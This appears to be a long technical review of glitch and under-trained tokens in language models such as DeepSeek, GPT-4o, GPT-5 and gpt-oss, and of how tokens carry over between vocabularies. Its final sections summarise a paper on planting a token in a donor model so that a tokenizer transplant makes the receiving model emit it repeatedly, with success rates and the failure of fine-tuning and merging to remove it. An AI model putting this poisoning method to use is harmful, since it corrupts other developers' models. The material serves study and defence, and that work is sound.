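V3 and R1 often react differently to the same token. When R1 receives one of the English glitch tokens on its own, it usually answers an arithmetic question that wasn't in the prompt, or treats the token as the marker that ends its reasoning and stops. With "asarangang", a fragment of "kasarangang", it invents humanities questions instead. When asked to define the same fragment, V3 reads it as a word such as "Angstrom" or "angle".

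Henry says that all the anomalous tokens carry over from V3 to R1, but ran the full search only on V3, so there is no count of how many of them R1 can repeat. Some results also vary within one model. V3 can usually write the token "Espesye", but it once gave a bizarre answer to it that Henry could not reproduce.

V3 and R1 differ most clearly on the markers that begin and end R1's reasoning. V3 handles them normally, but R1 misreads them when a user types them. Henry got around this by asking V3 about the end marker and then switching to R1 in the same conversation. With V3's answer in the context, R1 recognised the marker, but it then entered an endless loop of trying to end its reasoning and replying to itself.

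### What post-training changes and what it leaves alone

Post-training can also make unstable tokens stable. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B writes gibberish when a prompt contains the special tokens of the chat format. The tuned version uses the same tokens in every conversation.

Tokens that are rare in the post-training data should change much less. Cai and colleagues provide indirect evidence from marks they planted on under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat. The model still gave the planted answer after they fine-tuned it further on four datasets, including one of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. They attribute this to the tokens' rarity in the later data. An untreated glitch token would presumably keep its faulty embedding for the same reason, but they tested only an association they had planted themselves.

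Many of the tokens on Vicuna's list are common. The listed tokens make up at most 5 percent of the vocabulary but 6.7 percent of the tokens in Alpaca-52k. They occur almost 10 million times in one collection of 52,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, the kind of text LMSYS used to train Vicuna. A few very common punctuation tokens could account for most of these occurrences. Even so, rarity cannot explain why Vicuna fails on the common tokens, and further training has many chances to change how a model handles them. The lists of Li and colleagues probably mix a stable core of under-trained tokens with common ones that each model misspells or miscounts in its own way. This would explain why the lists overlap well above chance but far from completely.

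The prompt format may also cause differences between base and tuned models. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model to follow instructions and gave it text cut into unusual tokens. The model performed well if its training had used a template that separated the instruction from the answer. Training without any template lowered its spelling score from 0.786 to 0.070. A base model may therefore fail a repetition test because it does not follow the request, rather than because of the token.

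### Size, post-training or neither

The Llama 2 pair is the best evidence that size matters, but size is not the only difference between the two models. Meta trained each separately from different random starting values, and nobody has tested two 7-billion-parameter versions to measure the effect of those values. Newer pairs do not settle the question either. Tang and colleagues count fewer glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 8B version, but we cannot tell from the counts whether the larger model fails on the same tokens as the smaller one.

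In Li and colleagues' counts, Llama 2 13B shares 1,070 glitch tokens with the smaller Llama 2 model and 955 with Vicuna 13B. The percentage similarity is higher for Vicuna because it has fewer glitch tokens overall, which makes the union smaller. Li and colleagues see this higher percentage as a sign that size shapes which tokens fail, but their counts do not support that. They also do not specify the version of Vicuna. Early versions started from the first Llama and version 1.5 from Llama 2, so Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B may differ in post-training alone or in the base model as well.

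OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes or training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The test may partly explain the high overlap between their glitch tokens, since more than 80 percent of those tokens contain punctuation or other symbols, which are awkward to copy from inside quotation marks.

The difference in how V3 and R1 handle the reasoning markers almost certainly comes from what DeepSeek did after training the base model. The cause could be R1's post-training or the software that uses the markers to separate R1's reasoning from its answer. R1's invented arithmetic questions probably also come from its post-training, which relied heavily on mathematical problems, but Henry's examples are too few and too variable to measure the effect.

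Llama 2 would allow a better test of post-training because Meta also released the base models. Li and colleagues' prompts already contain solved examples, so a base model can follow them without a chat template. Testing each base model and its chat version several times would show which failures post-training adds or removes, and how many failures vary between runs.

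## OpenAI's vocabularies: predicting failures in closed models from open ones

OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 secret but publishes their vocabularies in a software library called tiktoken. Several open models use the same vocabularies or extended versions of them. Researchers can therefore look for suspicious tokens in an open model's embeddings and try them on a closed model.

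### One vocabulary in StableLM2, Llama 3 and Qwen

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries called cl100k. Stability AI adapted it for StableLM2, Meta added 28,000 entries for Llama 3, and Alibaba extended it to more than 150,000 for Qwen. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens in five of these models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Tested | Share confirmed |
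|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 12B | 100,288 | 138 | 1,997 | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 2,540 | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 | 2,540 | 18% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 2,966 | 83% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,047 | 2,968 | 69% |

Some tokens fail in several of these models. " ForCanBeConverted" is confirmed to fail in StableLM2, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 72B Chat, and "$PostalCodesNL" in Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 32B. The three companies behind these models put together their training data separately, so these strings are probably rare in most collections of text.

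The counts still differ by a factor of almost 18. The added entries explain part of the gap. Qwen's include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are typographically valid but never occur in normal text, and Llama 3's include the string "krvldkf". Unused special tokens may also account for some of the gap. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83 percent of the candidates failed, so the 2 percent limit probably ended the search with many unstable tokens still to be found, and the full count may be well above 2,450.

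The multi-digit tokens that StableLM2 inherited from cl100k are untrained in StableLM2, but GPT-4 uses them for ordinary numbers. StableLM2's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, so it should never produce these tokens. Land and Bartolo's search confirmed that they were untrained, but their check for unreachable tokens missed them because of a configuration error, which the developers later fixed. GPT-4 has no such digit rule, so a list of untrained tokens copied from StableLM2 without checking would include many that work in GPT-4.

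### How a space before the string changes the tokens

Before BPE applies any merge rules, the tokenizer splits the text into chunks using a fixed pattern, and no token can span two chunks. In many tokenizers, a chunk of letters can begin with a space. The cl100k pattern also allows many other single characters in that position, including punctuation marks and tabs, so the vocabulary contains entries such as "$PostalCodesNL" and "TokenNameIdentifier" with a tab in front.

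These entries are very sensitive to what precedes them. If a space comes before "$PostalCodesNL", the pattern puts the space and the dollar sign into one chunk and the letters into the next, so the tokenizer cannot produce the single token. The variable name therefore reaches the model as several pieces in code indented with spaces, but it can be one token in code indented with tabs. Land and Bartolo suggest that such tokens were more severely under-trained across models because of this sensitivity and the very specific content of the strings.

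A space before the dollar sign therefore changes the tokens, so a tester who types one may miss the failure. Quotation marks similarly hid the failure of "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" in DeepSeek-V3.

### From open models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Land and Bartolo's confirmation test for open models requires the probability of each token, so for closed models they used a prompt that requires only the written answer. They asked the model to put each element of a Python array called "passwords" on its own line and to copy the elements exactly, however strange they looked, because the user's application would otherwise break. Each password was a suspicious token, sometimes with a label such as "Llama2:" in front.

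The label makes it easier to see which model a token came from. It also keeps the string from starting with a space, which models often drop after a quotation mark even when the token is normal. Land and Bartolo found that this format produced fewer false alarms than other prompts.

They filled the array with tokens from the open cl100k models, including " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL", " typingsJapgolly" and the misspelled "useRalative". Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some models wrote a different string and then could not distinguish it from the original, which suggests that they misread the tokens as well as failing to write them. Others began to repeat themselves.

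This is good evidence that an open model can help identify unstable tokens in a closed one. It does not show how often the prediction is right, because Land and Bartolo chose the examples by hand and gave no success rate. Estimating that rate would require testing the closed model on a random sample of tokens that fail in Qwen or Llama 3, and on a comparison group of tokens that work in those open models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same tokens often failed in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which share this vocabulary, but this comparison includes no open model.

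Some unstable tokens in GPT-4 come from the same sources as GPT-2's. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) collects cases in which GPT-4 treated the Reddit username as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Two of these answers contain the letters d, j and l, so GPT-4 may have learned a little about the name's spelling.

### Using failures to identify a model's vocabulary

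Researchers can also infer which vocabulary a closed model uses from the strings on which it fails. Mistral has not consistently published the tokenizers of its commercial models. Land and Bartolo tested two of these models with tokens that were typically under-trained in Llama 2, such as " Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files") and " Portály", and with others that were under-trained in Mistral's open models, such as " febbra".

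Mistral Medium could not repeat the Llama 2 strings. Mistral's own tokenizer would probably have split most of them into other pieces, so this suggests that Medium used Llama 2's vocabulary. An early version of the model had already leaked as "miqu", and there were signs that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2 70B. The failures fit that account, but a model trained from scratch with Llama 2's tokenizer could have failed on the same strings.

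Mistral Large failed on strings from Mistral's own open models instead. It also occasionally wrote special tokens in its answers, including a marker for tool calls and a numbered control token. The tokenizer Mistral later released for its open 8x22B model contained both tokens.

The Claude 2 fragments that caused failures in Anthropic's Claude 2.1 were harmless in Claude 3. According to notes in Anthropic's software kit, Claude 2's tokenizer was not accurate for the newer models, so the fragments were probably no longer single tokens. Claude 3 also differs from Claude 2.1 in its training, but a new vocabulary is the simplest explanation for why all the failures disappeared at once.

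### The Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a new vocabulary called o200k, with about 200,000 entries. OpenAI kept it for later models, up to at least GPT-5. The few Chinese tokens in cl100k were mostly everyday phrases or programming terms, but o200k contains many long Chinese phrases from gambling advertisements and adult websites. About a hundred entries concern lotteries, and by one informal estimate, around a third of all the Chinese tokens are spam.

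The order of the entries shows how common this text must have been when OpenAI trained the tokenizer. "这里只有精品" ("only fine things here"), a phrase from spam pages, is entry 89721. The official political slogan "中国特色社会主义" ("socialism with Chinese characteristics") is entry 193825. The lower number suggests that the spam phrase was more frequent.

Land and Bartolo found that their methods also worked on this vocabulary. The under-trained tokens they identified in GPT-4o included the lottery advertisement " 天天中彩票APP" ("win the lottery every day app") and a single character that appeared to make the model end its answer.

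There are two explanations for the spam. OpenAI may have trained the tokenizer on raw web pages and removed the spam before it trained the model, which would leave the model with no examples of the spam tokens. Or it may have left the spam in, and the model learned to ignore those tokens. This could even be useful, because the spam would then affect only the embeddings of its own tokens, not those of ordinary words.

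GPT-2 shows that a model can learn to ignore such tokens. When an experimenter inserted a run of "ÃÂ" into the phrase "Paris is the capital of", GPT-2 still wrote about capitals and cities. But with "ertodd", a token from cryptocurrency spam, two of three continuations turned to cryptocurrency. Text after "ertodd" is usually about cryptocurrency, so the token helps the model predict what comes next.

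Some support for the first explanation came from work published in November 2023, in which researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data and didn't find much Chinese spam. ChatGPT's models still had the old vocabulary then, so the result doesn't show what was in GPT-4o's training data.

Spam is not the only source of trouble in o200k. These are some of the other tokens that GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini misread or fail to write:

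| Token | Origin | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CHKERRQ" | function name in C code | GPT-4o mini | could not write it |
| "CHANTABILITY" | end of "MERCHANTABILITY" | GPT-4o | spelled it as "Chanceability" |
| " GETGLOBAL" | programming term | GPT-4o mini | read it as "GETALLONG" |
| "中央値との差" | Japanese for "difference from the median" | GPT-4o | spelled it backwards in Latin letters |
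| "@おーぷん" | default username on a Japanese forum | GPT-4o | read it as another default username from the same forum |

DeepSeek-V3 usually completed "CHANTABILITY" to the right word, "MERCHANTABILITY", while GPT-4o produced a made-up one. Both vocabularies probably contain the fragment because the full word appears in capital letters in many software licences. The Japanese usernames resemble the Reddit names in GPT-2's vocabulary in that forum software prints them above a huge number of posts.

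### What the gpt-oss embeddings show

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their vocabulary as o200k plus extra tokens for a new chat format, with 201,088 entries in total. For the first time, outsiders could inspect embeddings that OpenAI had trained for this vocabulary.

A month later, an investigator used them to search for unstable tokens in GPT-5. As a demonstration, he asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", which means "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 answered with "ആളുകൾ", which apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. GPT-5 seems to have learned roughly what the token means without learning to write it, much as DeepSeek-V3 linked the Cebuano word "kasarangang" to temperature.

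The investigator then measured the length of every embedding in gpt-oss, apparently the larger model. About 936 tokens formed a separate group with very short vectors, centred on a length of about 2. The group consisted of:

- special tokens that OpenAI had reserved but not used
- the single bytes C4 and BF, and F5 to FF
- entry 20373, which holds the five bytes BE B3 E9 97 A8.

Unlike F5 to FF, the byte C4 occurs in UTF-8, as the first byte of letters such as "ā" and "č". But if every letter that starts with C4 has its own token, the tokenizer will never produce the token for C4 alone. Land and Bartolo describe the same effect for C2 and C3 in other vocabularies.

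Entry 20373 is the most informative. Its first two bytes represent 境 in GBK, an older Chinese encoding, and the other three represent 门 in UTF-8. Together the characters mean "border gate", and a single word should not mix encodings, so the token probably comes from corrupted text. Its low number means that the sequence was frequent in the tokenizer's training data, yet it seems never to have appeared in gpt-oss's training data. OpenAI must have trained the tokenizer and the model on different text, or cleaned the text before training the model.

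This leaves at most one ordinary text token in the short group. The spam tokens are at the opposite end of the scale, with some of the longest vectors outside English:

| Token | Meaning | Length |
|---|---|---|
| " accordingly" | | 246.7 |
| " code" | | 243.7 |
| "ocode" | end of "pseudocode" | 235.1 |
| "这里只有精品" | "only fine things here" | 212.4 |
| "彩娱乐彩票" | "colour entertainment lottery" | 207.7 |
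| "天天好彩票" | "daily good lottery" | 206.6 |

The English tokens at the top are very common or typical of reasoning about code. The investigator suggested either that OpenAI's final training stage was reinforcement learning on programming, during which the vectors of all the other tokens shrank slightly, or that training gave unusually large updates to words used in reasoning. Neither explains the spam tokens. Their long vectors are also far from the average embedding, unlike those of the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found near the centre in GPT-J.

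### How much an embedding's length can prove

A reader of the study objected that an embedding's length depends on several factors, so it cannot show whether a token appeared in training. Experiments that changed one factor at a time would be more reliable. The reader also pointed out that the vectors of unused tokens shrink only if the input and output tables are separate and the developer applies weight decay to the embeddings.

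OpenAI's own figures answer the question about the tables. Each vector has 2,880 components, so one table contains

201,088 × 2,880 = 579 million parameters

The model card lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two functions together, which is twice as many, so the tables must be separate. The card's description of training does not mention weight decay, so that part of the objection remains unanswered.

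It matters for the short group. The investigator attributed the short vectors to weight decay and proposed that their average length could reveal the number of training steps. But if the components of a vector start as random numbers with a standard deviation s, and weight decay multiplies them by a constant factor at every step, the length after T steps is about

length = s · √2880 · (1 − shrinkage per step)^T

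Since √2880 is about 53.7, an average length of 2 could mean either that s was 0.037 and the vectors never shrank, or that s was 0.1 and they shrank to 37 percent of their original length. In OLMoE, where weight decay did apply, unused vectors shrank to a few trillionths, so gpt-oss was trained either with much weaker decay or with no decay on its embeddings.

The long spam vectors are easier to interpret because weight decay can shrink the input vector of an absent token but cannot lengthen it. The unused entries ended up with lengths of about 2. A spam token whose vector is longer than 200 has therefore almost certainly appeared in training, unless OpenAI copied the table from an earlier model, in which case the token appeared in that model's training. This is evidence that OpenAI did not remove all of the spam before training.

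Nobody has yet explained why these vectors are longer than those of most ordinary words. The Adam optimizer enlarges the updates of rare tokens, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed for smaller models with tied tables. Something similar may have happened here, but nobody has tested this on gpt-oss.

### Asking GPT-5 to translate the tokens

The investigator next asked whether the models understood the spam. He selected the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors in gpt-oss and asked three versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models to name the language and translate each token into English. Each model had four attempts per token. The published table has 49 rows, which add up as follows:

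| Model | All four correct | Two or three correct | One correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not too obscure to translate. Its tokenizer presumably splits the strings into ordinary pieces. Accuracy did not consistently increase with model size in either family. The smaller gpt-oss model did better than the larger one, and GPT-5 nano did better than GPT-5 mini.

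The open models' failures predict GPT-5's fairly well. GPT-5 never translated 19 of the 49 tokens correctly. gpt-oss-120b also failed every time on 15 of those 19 (79 percent), but on only 11 of the other 30 (37 percent). gpt-oss-20b failed every time on 13 of the 19 and 5 of the other 30. All five models failed every time on 11 tokens.

These numbers are small, and four attempts give only a rough score. One string appears twice in the table, perhaps because two tokens differ only by a space. GPT-5 translated it correctly in two or three of four attempts in one row and never in the other. The sample contains only tokens with very long vectors, so the prediction may work better or worse for other tokens.

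The investigator concluded from the correct answers that GPT-5 had seen certain phrases from adult websites in training. This is a sound inference for tokens that GPT-5 translates reliably. A token's number carries no information about its spelling or meaning, so a model can learn these only from training that involves the token. That training could use text from the original site, but lists of banned phrases or translated examples would also teach the model something.

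The reverse inference is much weaker. The investigator thought the tokens that the models did not recognise were probably not in their training data. But "彩娱乐彩票", which no model ever translated, has a vector of length 207.7 in gpt-oss. By the argument above, that token did appear in training, either of gpt-oss or of the model whose table gpt-oss inherited. The models may have seen it only in long runs of advertising, from which they could learn little about its meaning.

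### Did the phrases come from GitHub?

The investigator noticed that the recognised phrases tended to have more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some came from spam projects and others from lists of words for content filters to block. Across the tokens, the number of search results and the number of correct answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.448, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they have no relationship.

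We would expect a moderate correlation if OpenAI had trained its models on these GitHub pages, but also if phrases that are common on GitHub were common everywhere else. The investigator acknowledged this and called the evidence for GitHub weak. A better test would compare phrases that are frequent on GitHub but rare on the rest of the web with phrases that are rare on GitHub but frequent elsewhere.

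The agreement between GPT-5 and gpt-oss does not establish shared training data either. They share a vocabulary, and one company filtered the text for both. Any two models with o200k might fail on the same spam tokens if their developers removed most of the spam, just as GPT-J and Phi-2 both fail on " SolidGoldMagikarp" after training on different data. The model card mentions one direct connection between the datasets, which is that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear content. Those filters would hardly affect lottery advertisements. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an o200k model from another developer, trained on text unrelated to OpenAI's.

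### Reports from newer closed models

For models released since GPT-5, the public evidence consists mostly of user complaints, few of which identify a token. The clearest case is in the OpenAI forum thread *Unable to output the word "yieldTime" or "yield_time" from gpt 5.6 sol*, where a user reported that GPT-5.6 Sol kept changing both variable names to "yield-time". Others reproduced the problem in ChatGPT and in their own software. One user asked for all three spellings ten times, naming the style of each. The model wrote "yield_time" correctly in the first two rounds but wrote "yield-time" instead in the remaining eight.

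The model also seemed to misread its own output. In a programming task that required about 15 lines, it wrote correct code, declared it wrong, and needed four attempts. A user looked up "yield_time" in o200k and found two ordinary tokens, "yield" and "_time", with no sign of a lack of training. The problem also occurred in GPT-5.6 Terra but not in GPT-5.6 Luna, so if the three share a vocabulary, the tokens alone cannot be the cause.

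The user suggested that the cause could be a fault in how the model processes the embeddings, or software around the model that treats "yield" as a special word. Both are hard to check because OpenAI does not provide token probabilities when the model is reasoning.

Other reports are harder to interpret. AndroidInsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* ("A word that breaks ChatGPT on Android") describes a user who asked for a Serbian translation of a sentence containing "полупозвонок", a Russian medical term for a malformed vertebra. According to the user, ChatGPT produced three screens of nonsense. The site suggested a glitch token as a possible cause but did not check how the tokenizer splits the word, and its reporter got a normal translation.

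Repetition is not a reliable sign of an unstable token. In the forum thread *Regression*, a developer found that GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote its opening reply twice in a row. The developer was billed for the second copy's tokens, so the model had generated both copies and the app had not displayed one reply twice. The developer did not link the repetition to any string. Reports of repetition loops in GPT-6 call for the same caution. A loop is evidence of an unstable token only if the same string keeps causing it and the loop does not occur when that string is split into different tokens.

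It is also unclear whether GPT-6 still uses o200k. If it does, the gpt-oss embeddings provide a list of candidates to test. If OpenAI has changed the vocabulary, many of those candidates will probably be as harmless in GPT-6 as Claude 2's fragments were in Claude 3.

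## Moving a vocabulary from one model to another

Qwen and Llama 3 learned their extended vocabularies during their main training, but anyone who has a model's weights can change its vocabulary after training. Some tools do this without any further training. A token that causes no trouble in one model can disrupt another model when it is moved there.

### Why developers replace a vocabulary

A vocabulary built mostly from English text splits text in other languages into many short tokens, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. In a typical replacement, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models a Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000 entries in place of the original 151,000, which removed about 68 percent of the embedding parameters. The models kept much of their performance on harder benchmarks but did worse on easier ones that depend more on language modelling.

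Developers also replace vocabularies to combine models. Merging averages the weights of two models, so each row of the embedding tables must stand for the same token in both. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, so the two need a common vocabulary.

*Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) describes the older approach, which sets each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces that used to spell it, then continues training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses such averages for both the input and output embeddings. They are only a starting point, because an averaged output embedding lies inside the convex hull of the others, so a model without an output bias can't choose that token at temperature 0. Some developers instead start every new token at the average of the whole vocabulary. *Grounded Token Initialization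 for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out that this gives all the new tokens the same embedding, so the model has no way to distinguish them.

Purason and colleagues cite earlier findings that replacing a tokenizer takes extensive further training, and that larger vocabulary extensions need longer training.

### Building a token from shared ones

Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, propose a method that skips the training. It is available in mergekit-tokensurgeon, part of an open-source toolkit for merging models. The model that supplies the vocabulary is the donor, and the tokens that both models already have serve as anchors. The receiving model keeps its own vectors for the anchors. For every other token t, the tool does the following:

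1. It finds the anchor whose donor vector best matches the donor vector of t.
2. It calculates the weight that brings the two closest, and looks for the anchor that best matches what is left over.
3. It repeats this, recalculating all the weights each time, until it has k anchors. Goddard and Neto recommend 64.
4. It applies the same weights to the receiving model's vectors for those anchors.

In symbols, with w(j) for the weight of anchor j:

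donor vector of t ≈ Σ w(j) · donor vector of j

new vector of t = Σ w(j) · receiving model's vector of j

The method transfers only the weights from one model to the other, so the two models' vectors can have different lengths and numbers of components. With eight anchors, it builds Qwen 2.5's token " várias" (Portuguese for "several") mainly from " varias", " varios" and " diversas". It also subtracts a little of " Brief", which has no obvious connection to " várias".

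Negative weights let the new vector lie outside the convex hull of the anchors. Goddard and Neto consider this an advantage over averaging, because it lets the method match more of the donor's vectors. Negative weights also let a new token score higher than every anchor it was built from, which averaging does not allow.

### How the same weights give a different vector

The method should work well if the receiving model's anchors are roughly a rotated copy of the donor's. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so any weighted sum keeps its relation to the other tokens. Goddard and Neto give this as the reason the method works, but they do not claim that it holds for every pair of models.

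Two anchors are enough to show what happens when it does not hold:

| | Donor | Receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Anchor B | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| New token, 1 × A − 1 × B | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.6) |
| Length of the new token | 1.41 | 0.63 |

The donor's anchors are 90 degrees apart and the receiving model's are 37 degrees apart, so no rotation turns one pair into the other. The subtraction also cancels most of the vector in the receiving model.

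The shorter vector can still be more disruptive. Suppose the donor's hidden states are usually close to (1, 1). Both anchors then score 1 and the new token scores 0, so the donor rarely ranks it above them. If the receiving model's hidden states are usually close to (1, −2), the anchors score 1 and −0.4, and the new token scores highest at 1.4.

### Damage from ordinary transplants

Replacing a vocabulary often harms a model without anyone intending it. Goddard and Neto moved Llama 3's vocabulary into Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model that shares about 54 percent of its tokens with Llama 3. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

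| Vectors of the new tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.5% | 55.9% |
| Weighted sums of 64 anchors | 62.2% | 14.6% |
| Average of the vocabulary | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Zeros | 58.5% | 3.3% |
| FOCUS, an older method meant to precede training | 23.0% | 0.8% |

Goddard and Neto attribute the collapse in maths to a difference in how the models tokenize numbers. Mistral NeMo splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 has 1,110 tokens for strings of one to three digits. When Goddard and Neto moved NeMo's vocabulary into Qwen 2.5 7B, which also splits numbers into single digits, the GSM8K score fell only from 82.6 to 78.0 percent.

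In a third test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's GSM8K score fell from 6.8 to 1.4 percent after it received Qwen's vocabulary. The change in how numbers were split is a more likely cause than poor vectors. Llama had learned numbers in groups of three digits and now received them one digit at a time. Both vocabularies contain the ten digits, so the tool copied their vectors unchanged, and the score was exactly the same when all the new tokens had zeros for vectors.

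A single bad vector can also dominate a model's output. In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) added medical words to eight models. They argue that a weighted sum misses much of a word's meaning because the network builds that meaning in later layers. For example, the vectors of "pal", "at" and "able" hold little of the meaning of "palatable". Their method trains each new input embedding until the model processes the single token much as it processed the separate pieces.

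This worked in seven of the models. Llama 3.2 3B, however, always generated the same new token, and none of its definitions of the new words were correct. The model ties its embeddings, so the trained input vector also served as an output vector. The method did not limit the vector's length, and one token's vector became very long. When Dobler and colleagues also trained the new tokens' vectors on ordinary text prediction, 69 to 80 percent of the definitions were correct, depending on the balance between the two training goals. The instruction-tuned version also ties its embeddings but did not have this problem.

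The multiple-choice tests hardly revealed the fault. The broken model scored 56.2 percent on medical questions, compared with 57.9 percent for the best repaired version. Such tests usually compare only the probabilities of the listed answers, so a token outside those answers can dominate generated text without affecting the score.

A tokenizer can also keep producing an entry after developers remove its merge rule. This happened with one entry in the Indic model because the software also looked up whole entries directly. The developers eventually reused the entry as a marker between files.

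### A token that is harmless only in the donor

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone could cause this kind of failure on purpose. In the paper's threat model, an attacker publishes a donor model with one extra vocabulary entry and its vector. The attacker can read the target model's public weights but cannot change them, the transplant software or the rest of the donor. The donor works normally. When a developer moves its vocabulary into the target, the software builds a vector that makes the target write the extra token repeatedly.

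The attacker also chooses the token's text. This text could make the answers useless, insert an insult into otherwise readable text, or add a tag that reveals where the vocabulary came from.

The researchers tested the method of Goddard and Neto on 65 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters, and checked the effect with three older methods, CLP, WECHSEL and FOCUS. They measured the share of answers that contained the planted token at least once. They used three sets of 256 prompts and sampled the answers at temperature 1, so a token could appear without having the highest score.

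Five small models gave 20 ordered pairs. In 10 of these, the token appeared in at least half of the receiving model's answers on one of the prompt sets, but in no more than 5 percent of the donor's on any set. In 13 pairs it appeared in at least a fifth. These are the highest rates across the three sets for six of the pairs:

| Donor | Receiving model | Rate in donor | Rate in receiving model |
|---|---|---|---|
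| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Ministral 3B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Ministral 3B | 0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen2 0.5B | 0% | 1.6% |

The direction of the transplant strongly affects whether the attack works. The attack can also work between models of the same family. It succeeded every time from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, though it failed between the two Qwen models.

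Liu and colleagues found six pairs of models in which an ordinary transplant, one without a planted token, did little damage. In these pairs, the planted token still appeared in 91 to 100 percent of answers on at least one prompt set. Other ordinary transplants did much more damage, which could have made the models easier to disrupt. For example, Gemma 2's vocabulary raised Qwen3 0.6B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 26 to 596.

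The same donor can be used against many models. Gemma 2 2B worked as a donor against 13 receiving models from five families, with a separate token for each. The average rate was above 99 percent in eight of them and above 68 percent in ten, while the donor's own rate never exceeded 3 percent. Some tokens also worked on models they were not designed for. One appeared in up to 77 percent of answers from its intended target, Gemma 2 2B, and in up to 76 percent of those from Ministral 3B.

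An unusual vector is probably not enough to cause the failure. In two model pairs, the researchers inserted a random vector of normal length and a much longer one, and neither token ever appeared in the receiving model's answers.

These results reverse the usual pattern of transfer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails in GPT-J and Phi-2 because each model has learned too little about it. Here the donor does not have the fault, and the receiving model gets weights that suit the donor's vectors but not its own. The symptom is also the opposite of the usual one, because the receiving model cannot stop writing the token.

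"Stable in the donor" refers only to this test, in which nobody asks the model to produce the token. The donor never learned to use the token and might well fail to repeat it on request, so the token could count as unstable in both models under a repetition test.

### What fine-tuning and merging leave in place

Developers often fine-tune a model after changing its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues tried this with LoRA, a cheap method that trains small additions to a model's layers and leaves the original weights fixed. They gave two affected models three kinds of training and tested each on ten sets of prompts. The table shows how often the planted token still appeared on three of these sets:

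| Receiving model | Training data | General instructions | Maths problems | Encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | general instructions | 3% | 70% | 99% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | maths problems | 64% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | general instructions | 3% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | maths problems | 80% | 1% | 94% |

Fine-tuning mostly suppressed the token on prompts like those in the training data. A developer who tests only on similar prompts would wrongly conclude the problem is gone. Larger LoRA additions helped with some prompts, but even with the largest, the rate on encyclopedia text was still 88 percent.

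The LoRA additions changed the attention and feed-forward layers but not the embedding tables, so the planted vector stayed the same. Training the output embeddings as well should work better, because their updates are largest for tokens that wrongly get a high probability, but the LoRA experiments do not test this.

Merging the affected model with a clean one did not help. The clean model has no row for the planted token, so the software copied that row from the affected model, and the rate stayed at or near 100 percent with three merging methods.

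### Checking a pair of models and the new tokens

The planted vector looks ordinary in the donor, so inspecting the donor is not enough. Land and Bartolo's detection software missed the token in all 20 small pairs. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a filter that checks a single property of the donor's vectors cannot catch most planted tokens without rejecting many normal ones.

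The proposed diagnostic compares the two models' anchors using the generalized singular value decomposition, which finds the weights for which the weighted sum of anchors differs most in relative length between the models. In the two-anchor example, the weights 1 and −1 give a vector that is 0.45 times as long in the receiving model as in the donor. The weights 1 and 1 give (1.8, 0.6) in the receiving model, which is 1.34 times as long as the donor's (1, 1). All other combinations give ratios between these two. If the receiving model's anchors were a rotated copy of the donor's, the ratio would always be 1.

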